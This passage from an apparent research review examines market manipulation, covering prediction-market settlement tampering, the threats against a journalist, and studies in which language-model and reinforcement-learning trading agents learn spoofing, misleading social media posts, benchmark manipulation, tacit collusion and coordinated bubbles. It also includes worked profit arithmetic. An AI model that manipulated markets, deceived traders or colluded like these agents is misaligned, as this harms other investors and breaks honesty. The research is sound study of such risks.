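Citizens in this model are more trusting than the investors in Benabou and Laroque's, who discount what a speaker with money at stake tells them. In *Merchants of doubt*, Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020) consider a campaign group whose credibility is in question. A company can respond by creating an opposing think tank, which in their model acts as a possible radical and not as a credible moderate. This comes close to active defence, since the think tank's purpose is to counter a critic. Bramoullé and Orset also note that real firms have spent heavily to discredit unfavourable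 findings as well as to promote favourable ones.

### Language-model traders in laboratory bubbles

Two groups of researchers have had language models trade in an experimental market that economists have long used to study price bubbles among human traders. Every trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend is 0.7, so the fundamental value of a share is 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout, and any higher price is an error.

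The results look contradictory. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) concludes that language models are "textbook-rational" and mostly trade near 14. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) reports that prices on average rose above 14 in the early rounds and then came back down, as they do when people trade. The table gives the typical distance between price and value in markets where all 20 traders ran on the same model. This distance is the square root of the average squared error in each paper.

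| Traders | Ouyang and Sui | Henning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Most accurate model | 0.03 (DeepSeek V3) | 0.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Least accurate model | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) |
| People (average price) | not tested | 20.7 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Ouyang and Sui tested fourteen models, Henning and colleagues tested six, and both found that behavior varied widely between models. Three of Henning's six models produced something like the bubbles seen in human markets, as did one of three markets that mixed all six. "Textbook-rational" therefore describes Claude and GPT-4o better than the whole group.

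But those same two models strayed much further from 14 in Ouyang and Sui's market, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. The studies used different prompts, and Ouyang and Sui ran 20 rounds after three for practice, while Henning and colleagues ran 30. Ouyang and Sui also paid a bonus of 5 units for each accurate price forecast, up to 20 a round, a large sum for a trader whose starting portfolio is worth 156. Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model, so chance may have played a part. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. These results suggest that language-model traders can produce bubbles, usually smaller than those of people, but that knowing which model is trading isn't enough to predict reliably whether one will form.

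Ouyang and Sui's traders also wrote down their plans, and a separate language model scored these notes from 0 to 1 for signs of twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the notes scored about 0.2 higher for knowingly riding a bubble and about 0.18 higher for chasing momentum, which means buying because the price has been rising. The traders also wrote slightly more often about the problem of when to sell. The prompt stated that the share was worth exactly 14, so traders who paid more need not have been mistaken about its value, though they could still be wrong about what others would pay.

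The reasons a model writes down may not be the real causes of its trades, but Ouyang and Sui also changed the reasoning directly through the prompt. Prices were about 17 with the standard prompt, 22 when the prompt encouraged momentum-chasing, and 15 when it discouraged it. Making models think for longer may help less, since Ouyang and Sui cite another experiment in which more reasoning effort reduced speculation but did not end it.

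Profiting from an error is weaker evidence of a willingness to mislead than attacking its correction. An agent that buys during a bubble needs only a forecast that the price will keep rising, and it may buy for the same reason when the price is right. An agent that attacks a correction is trying to influence other people's beliefs for profit. Neither experiment could have detected this, because the traders could not message one another and had no correction to suppress. It is unclear whether anyone else has tested it. Shkolnikov's proposed test, in which a model can deny its own insider trading, concerns the agent's conduct rather than investors' beliefs about a share.

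A direct test would give an agent overpriced shares and access to a public message board, then have another trader post an accurate correction. The agent could confirm the correction, ignore it or attack it. Repeating the trial with no shares, and again with a short position, would show whether any attacks by the agent depended on whether it stood to profit from the error.

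## Prediction markets: changing the report that settles a bet

In a prediction market, where people bet on events, a bettor can profit by misleading other bettors or by changing the official result that settles the bet. For example, someone who bets on rain could pour water into the rain gauge.

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on rain tomorrow costs 30 cents, bettors put the chance of rain at about 30%. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026.

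### What a false settlement is worth

Someone who owns "Yes" contracts can sell them early at a higher price if other bettors come to think "Yes" is more likely. Or she can hold them until settlement, when the platform declares a winner and her payout depends only on the reported outcome. If she owns x contracts that each pay $1, raising the probability of a "Yes" report by Δs is worth x · Δs dollars, minus the cost of the attempt and the expected penalty. With 100,000 contracts, a bribe that raises the probability from 10% to 30% is worth $20,000 before subtracting the bribe and the expected penalty.

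Well-informed bettors don't protect a market against a false settlement report, and they can make it cheaper to bet on one. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that contracts on the losing side trade near zero once an outcome is clear. At 2 cents each, 100,000 contracts cost $2,000 and pay $100,000 if the platform settles the market wrongly. A 3% chance of corrupting the result therefore makes the bet profitable on average, before counting the cost of the attempt and any penalty.

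Kalshi decides outcomes itself. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a deposit, and the proposal stands unless somebody challenges it. If it is challenged, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote, and their decision settles the market even if it is wrong. In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. It settled as "Yes" even though there was no qualifying agreement. The wrong result alone doesn't prove corruption, since voters can misread the rules.

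Liu and colleagues propose that voters put up at least as much money as a wrong result could earn, and lose it if a later review finds that they voted falsely. Voters would also need to be paid for checking the facts. In a simulation with past Polymarket data, about $120 or less was enough for 99% of the markets their system accepted, assuming mid-range checking costs.

### The threats against Emanuel Fabian

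On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Polymarket was taking bets on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under its rules, intercepted missiles did not count, even if their debris caused damage. Strangers began asking Fabian to write that only interceptor fragments had fallen, he recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026). He refused because video showed an explosion far too large for debris. He also had verbal confirmation from the Israeli military, according to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026).

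Somebody then circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to promise the correction. A bettor offered another journalist part of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. A man calling himself Haim wrote that he stood to lose $900,000 and would spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian. He described Fabian's family and gave him 90 minutes to comply. Fabian considered giving in because the detail was so small, but he expected the bettors to return with more demands. He went to the police and published an article about the threats, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

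The forged email could mislead other bettors and the token holders who would vote. The threats and the offer of money were attempts to change the evidence itself.

News reports give very different sums for this market. Fabian writes that people had wagered more than $14 million on the 10 March contract. The Washington Post reports that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of that day and that bettors wagered another $7 million during the dispute. The $14 million is probably the total traded by 16 March, which counts a contract again each time it changes hands, while the $200,000 is what bettors had at risk at one moment. Double counting could also explain the gap. Dai and colleagues note that Polymarket's public records list each trade both as a whole and by the orders it filled, so adding up every entry doubles the volume. The Post's two figures add up to $7.2 million, and twice that is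 about $14 million, but this explanation is conjecture.

The pressure seems to have failed. The contract settled as "Yes", according to MEXC's *War and Prediction Markets* (2026), a republished blog post and a weak source.

### A war map and a weather sensor

In November 2025 Polymarket took bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. According to Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, "Yes" would win if a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group, showed any part of a certain intersection in red by the deadline. Later changes of control would not count. investingLive's *Event markets are begging to be gamed. Here is an example* (2025) reports that the bets totaled $1.3 million.

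Somebody edited the Institute for the Study of War's (ISW) map of the front line in Ukraine to show a Russian advance that had not happened, a Polymarket bet on the advance paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map, according to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. ISW (2025) confirmed that the edit was unauthorised. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the institute removed an employee and that some bettors stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents for a contract that pays $1.

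The timing of the edit suggests a betting motive but doesn't prove one, and accounts of the timing differ. According to 404 Media, the false advance was on the map before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington. ISW dates the edit to the following night. The bet's deadline was 11:59 p.m. Washington time on the 15th, so an edit after midnight would have been too late to affect the bet under its published terms.

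In the Paris case, Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the city's temperature using one sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 6 April 2026 its reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes while other sources showed different figures, according to Euronews (2026). One user who had bet on more than 21°C when forecasts were around 18°C made almost €30,000. A second spike followed, which Euronews dates to 19 April and DL News to 15 April. Betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

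The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering, citing physical findings on an instrument. NPR (2026) reports that the trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. The popular theory that somebody used a hairdryer began as speculation on internet forums. In late April the authorities were still investigating, so tampering was suspected on good evidence but not proven, and the culprit was unknown.

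### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

When a bet settles on a market price, a bettor can change the result by trading the asset. Dai and colleagues, at Stanford and Singapore Management University, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single closing price, which the data service Chainlink calculated from many exchanges. Prices on different exchanges stay close together, so a large purchase on Binance, the largest exchange, could also move Chainlink's figure.

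In an invented example, a trader buys 20,000 contracts on the unlikely side at 8 cents each, for $1,600. Seconds before the close, she buys $1.5 million of Bitcoin to push the price above the level at which her contracts pay out, then sells it at a loss of 0.02%, or $300. If this works one time in three, she makes nearly $4,800 per attempt on average. Chainlink correctly reports a price that she has distorted.

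The researchers compared Binance trading in the 100 days before Polymarket launched any such contracts with trading in the eight weeks after the five-minute contract opened on 12 February 2026. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. The rise was greatest when the bet was still close to even and a small push could decide it. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news should last.

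They then selected the 10% of windows with the most lopsided final trading (1,613 of 16,073). The table shows how often the less likely side won.

| Favourite's chance ten seconds before the close | Other side wins in normal windows | Other side wins after a push in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

Dai and colleagues classed 821 accounts as manipulators because each had made at least $2,000 across five or more of these windows. Together, the accounts made $8.2 million during the windows and roughly broke even the rest of the time. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows.

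These figures are less conclusive than they look. Sudden real news can also cause one-sided trading and overturn a favourite, and any group chosen for its winnings will look skilled. The $8.2 million leaves out fees and whatever the traders lost on Bitcoin, and the researchers could not match Polymarket accounts to Binance ones. They have a good answer to the innocent explanation that market makers were buying Bitcoin to hedge their bets. Nearly decided bets leave almost nothing to hedge, yet pushes overturned a third of them.

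A change in Polymarket's rules provides better evidence that the late trading was manipulation and not a response to news. On 30 July, a month after the paper first appeared, Polymarket announced that it would settle bets on an average price. From 14 August the average covered the final minute, so pushing the price in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its earlier effect. The excess trading in those seconds fell from 30% to 13%, and it no longer clustered in undecided bets. The new rule would not have affected the arrival of news, so news is unlikely to explain the drop. The 921 accounts that fitted the manipulator definition in the 79 days before the switch made $7.4 million in suspect windows during that period, and $8,000 in 79 days under the one-minute average.

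A longer betting window also helps. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract raised final trading by only about 7%, probably because the price has more time to move so far from its starting level that one push can't decide the bet.

### Can a manipulator make prices more accurate?

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that manipulation can improve a market's forecasts. Their manipulator wants a particular price, perhaps to make a candidate look popular, and is willing to lose money to get it. Other traders know that she may be present and allow for her average bias, but they can't predict exactly what price she wants. Her trades therefore create errors that informed traders can profit from correcting, which gives more traders a reason to become informed.

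Suppose research on an election costs $500 and gives a trader a better estimate of what a contract is worth, which she can use to buy or sell 10,000 contracts. If the price is usually wrong by 3 cents, trading on the research earns $300, so nobody does it. If a manipulator pushes the error to 8 cents, the same trade earns $800. Several traders may then do the research, and their trades can leave the price closer to the truth than it was without the manipulator.

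The argument holds only if some traders suspect manipulation, can discover the truth at a reasonable cost, and have the money and time to trade on it. The contract must also pay out according to the truth.

Dai and colleagues cite two studies of attempts to manipulate prices in prediction markets. In a laboratory study by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter, traders expected biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. A historical study by Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf found that real attempts at manipulation moved prices only briefly.

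In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and found that the effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probability estimates were harder to manipulate. Other users had little reason to suspect the trades and may have assumed they reflected real information, and play money gives people little reason to do much research. The result therefore applies more to small, quiet markets than to those with millions of dollars at stake.

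None of this research covers corruption of the report. Suppose a trader knows that an event has happened, and "Yes" trades at 60 cents. She would normally buy and collect $1. But if she thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will corrupt the report, "Yes" is worth only 50 cents to her, and she does better to sell. Her trade then moves the price towards the report she expects and away from the truth. Late bettors in the Fabian market similarly had to predict the result of a vote, regardless of what had actually hit the ground.

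Bettors on the other side have a reason to defend an accurate report. One trader stood to win $1.6 million if the Fabian market settled as "Yes". But these bettors would have to expose the forgery or persuade the voters, since buying more contracts would not protect Fabian.

The Bitcoin contract fails the same condition, because the manipulator changes the price that decides the bet. In Dai and colleagues' model, she makes the Bitcoin price less informative. However, they assume a fixed supply of informed traders, which rules out the benefit that Hanson and Oprea describe. In practice, traders have little time to do new research in ten seconds.

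### AI agents that bet

Programs already do much of the trading in these markets. The accounts that Dai and colleagues class as market makers average at least 50 trades per five-minute window when active. Few people could keep up that rate by hand, but a program doesn't need AI to do it. Developers have also built programs that use language models to bet. Polymarket published free code in 2024 for agents that read news and place bets, and agents from the software project Olas have traded on Omen, a smaller prediction market, since 2023.

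Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated an AI agent planting a false report to win a bet, or publicly identified one as responsible for the Fabian threats, the map edit or the Paris temperature spikes. This is weak evidence that no agent has done this, because an account's trading record doesn't show who or what wrote a message to a journalist.

The tools needed vary by case. A reinforcement-learning trader could in principle learn the Bitcoin push from its rewards, since the push consists entirely of orders. The campaign against Fabian used emails, phone messages, calls and a forged screenshot, and a language-model agent with an email account could do much of that. The agent would need a person's help to heat an airport sensor.

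## Trading agents that learn to mislead by trial and error

Researchers use simulated markets to test whether reinforcement-learning traders discover manipulation on their own. They give an agent ordinary actions and a reward for making money, then observe what it does after training. Some trained agents placed misleading orders, moved a benchmark or jointly inflated a price, and one may have learned to slant its social media posts. The evidence is much stronger for some of these results than for others.

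### How a trader learns an act that pays off later

A misleading message usually earns nothing at the moment of posting. The profit comes afterwards, when other people have reacted, so a learner that counted only immediate rewards would see no point in posting. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, deals with this by also counting the value of the situation that an action leads to:

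new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of next state − old estimate)

The value of the next state is the most the trader expects to earn from that state onward. The number γ is slightly below 1, so money earned later counts for a little less.

Suppose a trader owns 1,000 shares and posts good news about them. The post itself earns nothing, but some readers buy, and the trader then sells its shares for 70 cents each above the price before the post, a gain of $700. After enough trials, it has learned that owning shares while others are buying is worth about $700. From then on, each time it posts and reaches that state, its estimate of what posting is worth moves towards 0.99 × $700 = $693, so it learns to post for the sake of the later sale.

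A trading agent that learns by trial and error has to try a misleading post by chance before it can learn to use one. Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that designers set how often the agent tries an action other than the one it estimates to be best, and that this rate normally falls during training.

### A trader with a social media account

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement-learning trader control of a language model, a setup he believes nobody had studied before. About every 30 seconds, the trader receives data on its holdings and open orders, along with a series of snapshots of the orders waiting on the exchange, and outputs two numbers.

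Each of the trader's actions consists of two numbers. The first, from −2 to 2, is the size of its trade in thousands of shares, with negative numbers for sales. The second, from −1 to 1, is the sentiment of its next post. The trader may never be long or short more than 1,000 shares. Its reward is the percentage change in the value of its account since its last action.

Software turns the sentiment number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and puts it into a prompt for Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. The prompt also includes the latest orders and casts the model as an opinionated stock analyst who feels that way about the stock. After one very high number, the model wrote a post saying that Apple was about to experience a "MAJOR MOONSHOT" and praising a forthcoming iPhone. The trader never sees the post. Byrd instructed the trader only to maximise its reward, and it "did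 not know what its actions meant".

The audience is a second program, the sentiment trader. About once a minute it takes a random sample of recent posts, and another language model labels each one positive, neutral or negative with a confidence score. The program adds up the scores for each label and trades in the direction of the label with the highest total. Llama also wrote most of the posts in the feed, in advance, from samples of real orders. The sentiment trader never learns that a source is unreliable, so it doesn't discount what it reads as investors do in Benabou and Laroque's model.

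Both programs trade in a simulated exchange that replays every order placed on Nasdaq for eight companies and one fund on five days. Their orders can trade with the replayed ones and move the price. Byrd ran 180 trials in which the trader could only trade, four for each combination of stock and day. He then ran another 180 in which its posts also went into the sentiment trader's feed.

The trader's average profit was about 50% higher with posts than without, and its profit was higher for seven of the nine stocks. The sentiment trader's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to steer the sentiment trader's trades to its own advantage.

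### What the profit figures support

The table averages Byrd's published results across the nine stocks. Byrd does not present these results side by side or make the comparisons below.

| Average profit per trial | Trader | Sentiment trader |
|---|---|---|
| Each trading without the other | $518 | $10.91 |
| Both present, no posts by the trader | $533 | −$17.30 |
| Both present, with posts by the trader | $803 | −$19.75 |

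(Byrd's text gives $532.87 as the trader's average without the sentiment trader, but that is the average with both present.)

Posting coincided with $270 more profit for the trader but only $2.45 more in losses for the sentiment trader. One party's gain in a trade is another's loss, so about 99% of the extra profit came from the replayed orders. People placed those orders on a real day in the past and cannot cancel or change them when the price moves oddly.

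That does not rule out manipulation, since a manipulator can profit from third parties. If the sentiment trader's purchases lift the price, the trader can sell to anyone at the higher price. But the sentiment trader's results vary far less than the trader's, which suggests that the sentiment trader trades in small amounts. Small purchases hardly move the price of Apple or NVIDIA, so they seem unlikely to have produced a gain about a hundred times the sentiment trader's extra loss. In a real market, other traders would also have adjusted their orders.

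Luck is another possible explanation. For Apple, the trader with posts made $893 on average, but single trials ranged from a loss of $2,500 to a gain of $2,688. If all the trials are treated as independent, the overall rise of $270 is about 1.4 times its standard error, so a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in six even if the posts had no effect. A rise in at least seven of nine stocks could also be luck, since nine coin tosses come up heads at least seven times in about 9% of attempts.

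The four trials for each stock and day replay the same orders, so they are not fully independent. Comparing the two conditions day by day would remove the differences between good and bad days and could make the result look stronger, but the published averages are not detailed enough to do this.

Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of trading that the trader had practised on five times. Without the sentiment trader, it made an average of $518 in that hour and $20 in a later half hour of the same day. Byrd was interested in how the two programs interact, so he did not report how the trader with posts did on unfamiliar data. That trader may have learned what to do at particular moments of the familiar hour rather than a general way to use posts.

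Comparing the posts with the trader's holdings would give more direct evidence of manipulation. A manipulator should post good news when it is long and about to sell, and bad news when it is short. Byrd does not report this comparison and instead infers manipulation from the profits. His experiment shows that a developer can build such an agent with small, free language models, but it is weak evidence that the agent learned to mislead. Byrd suggests replacing the sentiment trader with one that learns, which could show how much manipulation makes readers ignore the feed.

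The posts contained falsehoods, although the trader chose only their tone. One post reported that traders had unloaded 10,000 shares within minutes, which had not happened, and accused other people of a pump and dump. Another said its author was "shorting big time" while waiting for the price to bounce, although a bounce would lose a short seller money. The language model that wrote these false details had nothing to gain from the price. The incentive came from the trader, which could not read or write. A developer who tested the two parts separately might find nothing wrong with the trader and only ordinary mistakes in the language model.

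### Spoofing without a spoofing action

The evidence is stronger for misleading orders. Simulated traders rewarded only for profit have learned to spoof, and Byrd published a paper in 2022 on training them not to. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas study more generally when the most profitable strategy includes spoofing.

Cartea and colleagues model a market maker, who earns money by buying at the best bid and selling at the slightly higher best offer. She dislikes holding a large inventory because its price may fall. A learning algorithm makes her decisions based on her inventory and the balance of waiting buy and sell orders. It can place ordinary orders but has no separate spoofing action. The researchers count a spoof when it places a large order on one side of the market and, at the next step, an order on the other side.

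They measure the balance of waiting orders as

ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

where V_b is the number of shares that traders are offering to buy at the best bid, and V_a the number they are offering to sell at the best offer. With 900 shares on the buying side and 300 on the selling side, ω is 0.5. Above 1/3 the market is "buy-heavy", and below −1/3 it is "sell-heavy".

On Nasdaq in April 2023, orders for the immediate purchase of Apple shares arrived about once every two seconds when the market was buy-heavy and once every 17 seconds when it was sell-heavy. A market maker with Apple shares to sell can therefore expect to find a buyer sooner if she first enters a large buy order. The purchase orders were smaller on average in a buy-heavy market, 62 shares against 146, but still added up to nearly four times as many shares a second. For Microsoft and Tesla, they were so much smaller in a buy-heavy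 market that they added up to fewer shares a second. A spoofer in those two stocks might sell a few shares sooner, but would not sell a large holding faster.

Cartea and colleagues used this model to derive conditions under which the best strategy includes spoofing. Every Nasdaq stock they examined met those conditions for some level of inventory tolerance. A market maker who minds holding inventory less will spoof more often, because the main risk is that somebody fills the large order. She spoofs less when the gap between bid and offer is narrow, and spoofing is never profitable when there is no gap.

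The market-making algorithm spoofs for two reasons. The first is to get rid of unwanted inventory, in which case it is better off if nobody fills the large order. The second is to make a quick profit by buying and selling. In that case it gains if somebody fills the large order, because the imbalance the order created helps it reverse the trade. Orders of the second kind mislead other traders in the same way, but they do not fit the usual definition of a spoof as an order that the trader intends to cancel.

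These results apply to any algorithm that finds the best strategy in the model. They don't show how long a real learner would take to find that strategy, or whether it would settle on a worse one. The model also assumes that traders react to a planted order as they would to a genuine one. Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption and found that spoofing remains worth learning if the planted order has a meaningful chance of tilting the market.

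They also studied two market makers with learning algorithms. When the algorithms learned while trading against each other, they came to coordinate, with one or both taking advantage of the other's spoofs. When each market maker trained her algorithm beforehand, the two sometimes coordinated and sometimes interfered with each other, depending on their starting inventories.

Not every simulated agent called a manipulator has learned to manipulate. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called the manipulator on cryptocurrency prices and gave it a bonus for trading often. Its trades had no effect on prices, so it could not have manipulated them. Its rapid trading is evidence of what such a bonus produces, but not of what an agent would learn if it were rewarded for profit.

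### Moving a benchmark at a loss

An agent can accept a loss on its trades to gain more on a contract whose payout depends on them, like a bettor who pushes the Bitcoin price. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market whose trades determine a benchmark. One trader also holds contracts outside the market that pay according to the benchmark. The other traders have no such contracts and follow simple rules, without learning or strategy.

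Shearer and Rauterberg tested two kinds of manipulator, one with a simple fixed strategy and one trained by reinforcement learning. Manipulation reduced the manipulator's earnings in the market itself but significantly increased its earnings from the benchmark. The traders' combined gains from the market fell, but their total gains rose once the manipulator's benchmark profit was included. The losses fall on people outside the market who hold the other side of the benchmark contracts, so a regulator who looked only at the market's own traders could mistake the manipulation for an improvement.

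The tactic works without changing anyone's beliefs, but it misleads anyone who uses the benchmark as an estimate of the asset's value.

### Finding manipulation in noisy prices

Random price movements may prevent any agent from finding a profitable way to manipulate a market. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested this in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* with a single trader whose purchases raise the price and whose sales lower it. A large order moves the price less per share than a small one. In their main experiments, the movement is proportional to the number of shares raised to the power 0.1, so an order for ten shares moves the price 1.26 times as far as an order for one.

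Suppose every order moves the price by one cent, whatever its size. A trader who buys ten shares one at a time, starting at $10.00, pays $100.45 and leaves the price at $10.10. She then sells all ten in one order for $101.00 and gains 55 cents, without knowing anything about the company. Large orders in the model also get a worse price, which limits her profit.

Economists call such a round trip price manipulation, but in this model it misleads no one, because a fixed formula stands in for all the other traders. Real traders would push the price up because they took her purchases as a sign of good news.

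Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two traders. The learner knew nothing about the formula and trained on 500 simulated rounds of 21 steps each. The conventional trader knew the formula but not its parameters, so it estimated them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders and then calculated the best strategy. The learner settled on buying small amounts for 20 steps and selling everything on the 21st. The table gives the average profit over 1,000 test rounds, in ten-thousandths of a unit of price. The conventional trader's figures are also averaged over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

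| Random movement per step | Learner, 500 rounds | Conventional, 500 orders | Conventional, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| Medium (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 |

The learner's profits at the low and medium levels are too consistent to be luck. With the same amount of data, the conventional trader lost heavily because errors in its estimates led it to trade far too much. With ten times as much data, it did better than the learner at the low level. The paper describes its profit at the medium level as statistically significant, but only 5% of the repetitions gave a significant result, about what chance alone would produce.

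The high level of random price movement matters most for real markets, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on the price of Microsoft shares. Neither trader made a reliable profit at that level. In the model, however, random movements do not reduce a strategy's expected profit; they only make it harder to detect. On the paper's figures, it would take roughly 30,000 rounds to clearly distinguish the average profit of the learner's tactic from luck. A short trial could therefore miss a tactic that makes money for an agent trading all day.

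The learner also had less to discover than the paper's title suggests. The simulation forced it to end each round with no shares, so it had to sell whatever it bought. Its reward formula counted money spent on shares as a gain, which pushed it towards buying in the first 20 steps. When the researchers reversed the sign of that term, it sold first and bought back at the end. It still had to learn to keep its purchases small, since large ones would have cost more than they earned. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learner can tune a manipulative strategy from little data, but weaker evidence that a reward for profit would lead it to one.

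An earlier simulation by Takanobu Mizuta, which Tsaknaki and colleagues cite, included traders who follow price trends. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most successful of many strategies and varies them, arrived at a pump-and-dump strategy that profited at these traders' expense.

### Collusion that leaves prices less accurate

When several learning traders share a market, each one's best strategy depends on what the others do. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few speculators, controlled by Q-learning algorithms, receive information about an asset's value before anyone else. The other participants are a market maker, long-term investors who ignore the information, and noise traders, who buy and sell at random.

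Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at $10 is worth $13, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. For simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares. If each buys the most profitable amount given the other's order, each buys 1,000 shares at $12 and gains $1,000. If each buys only 750, the price is $11.50 and each gains $1,125. But this restraint is hard to maintain, because either one could buy 1,125 shares instead and gain about $1,266 at the other's expense.

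The algorithms often learned restraint anyway. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude. Goldstein describes two ways this happened, depending on how much the noise traders moved the price.

With little noise, the algorithms used price triggers. In the example, a price well above $11.50 would show that somebody had bought too much, and both speculators would then trade aggressively for a while, lowering their profits. Each learned from experience that the extra gain from cheating was not worth the lower profits that followed.

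When there is a lot of noise, algorithms cannot detect from the price whether another has cheated. But if an aggressive order coincides with an unlucky price movement, the algorithm takes a large loss and lowers its estimate of that action's value. It then tries the action less often, so it may never gather enough experience to correct the estimate. All the speculators end up trading too cautiously, which is profitable for them as a group. Goldstein calls price triggers "artificial intelligence" and this learning bias "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of noise, collusion did not appear.

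Colluding speculators profit from an existing pricing error without misleading anybody. They correct less of the error than competing speculators would, leaving the price at $11.50 instead of $12 when the share is worth $13. This is close to profiting by silence, since other investors learn less of what the speculators know. More advanced learners would not necessarily collude more. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) found that when many traders use deep reinforcement learning, their experiments with new actions add noise to the market and lower their profits.

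### Planning agents that build a bubble together

In a second project by the same three economists, speculators learned to create an error instead of preserving one. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes agents with a planning module, which anticipates how today's trades will change the situations they face later. Goldstein contrasts these agents with the "reactive" algorithms in the collusion study, which only respond to past outcomes and did not produce the same pattern.

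The simulated market has two other important groups. Positive-feedback traders buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Arbitrageurs trade against prices that are too high or too low, but they have limited money. If their money were unlimited, they would sell as soon as the price rose above the asset's value, and no bubble could form.

For example, two speculators might be the first to learn of good news that raises the value of a share from $10 to $11. If they buy only until the price reaches $11, they get 10,000 shares at an average of $10.50, a gain of $5,000. If they keep buying until it reaches $12, they own 20,000 shares at an average of $11. Positive-feedback traders see the price rising quickly and start to buy. The speculators sell all 20,000 shares to these traders at an average of $12.50 and make $30,000. As the price falls, the feedback traders sell too,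 and it returns to $11. After bad news, the speculators can do the reverse by selling short until the price is too low and then buying back.

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, overexcited traders start the bubble, and each informed trader is too small to affect it alone. In Dou's model, the informed traders are few and large, and they inflate the bubble themselves. They still need to cooperate to do this, and Dou identifies two obstacles.

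The first is that a plan to sell together stops being in each speculator's interest once the bubble is large. With the price above $12, either speculator would do better by selling first. If one sells early at $12.80 a share, the other might get only $12.20. Each can foresee this, so neither has much reason to trust the plan from the start. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

The second obstacle is weak punishment. In the collusion study, speculators could punish a cheat by trading aggressively to spoil its profits. Dou finds that speculators have difficulty punishing a deviation when there is no large bubble, as can happen when one of them fails to join in the buying.

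The planning agents nevertheless learned to buy together and then sell together, again without communicating. They coordinated through what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which Goldstein describes as similar to the triggers in the collusion study but more complicated. The bubbles made prices more volatile than the news justified.

The agents converged on this strategy when feedback trading was strong, which suggests that they bought above the fundamental value because other traders would follow. If the purchases had come from a quirk of the learning process, one would expect them to appear even with few feedback traders to exploit. Whether the law treats such conduct as manipulation is a separate question.

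Goldstein described both projects as works in progress. He argues that their results should carry over to real markets better than those of laboratory experiments on people, because AI agents cannot tell an experiment from the real thing and so have no reason to behave differently. But even an algorithm that follows the same rules in both places may act differently in a real market, because the other traders there react differently. The bubble strategy depends on how strongly people chase rising prices and how much money arbitrageurs have, and the researchers chose both. Real trend-followers could also become more cautious after losing money, though newcomers may replace those who give up, as seems to happen in cryptocurrency pumps.

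## Language-model agents that deceive for profit

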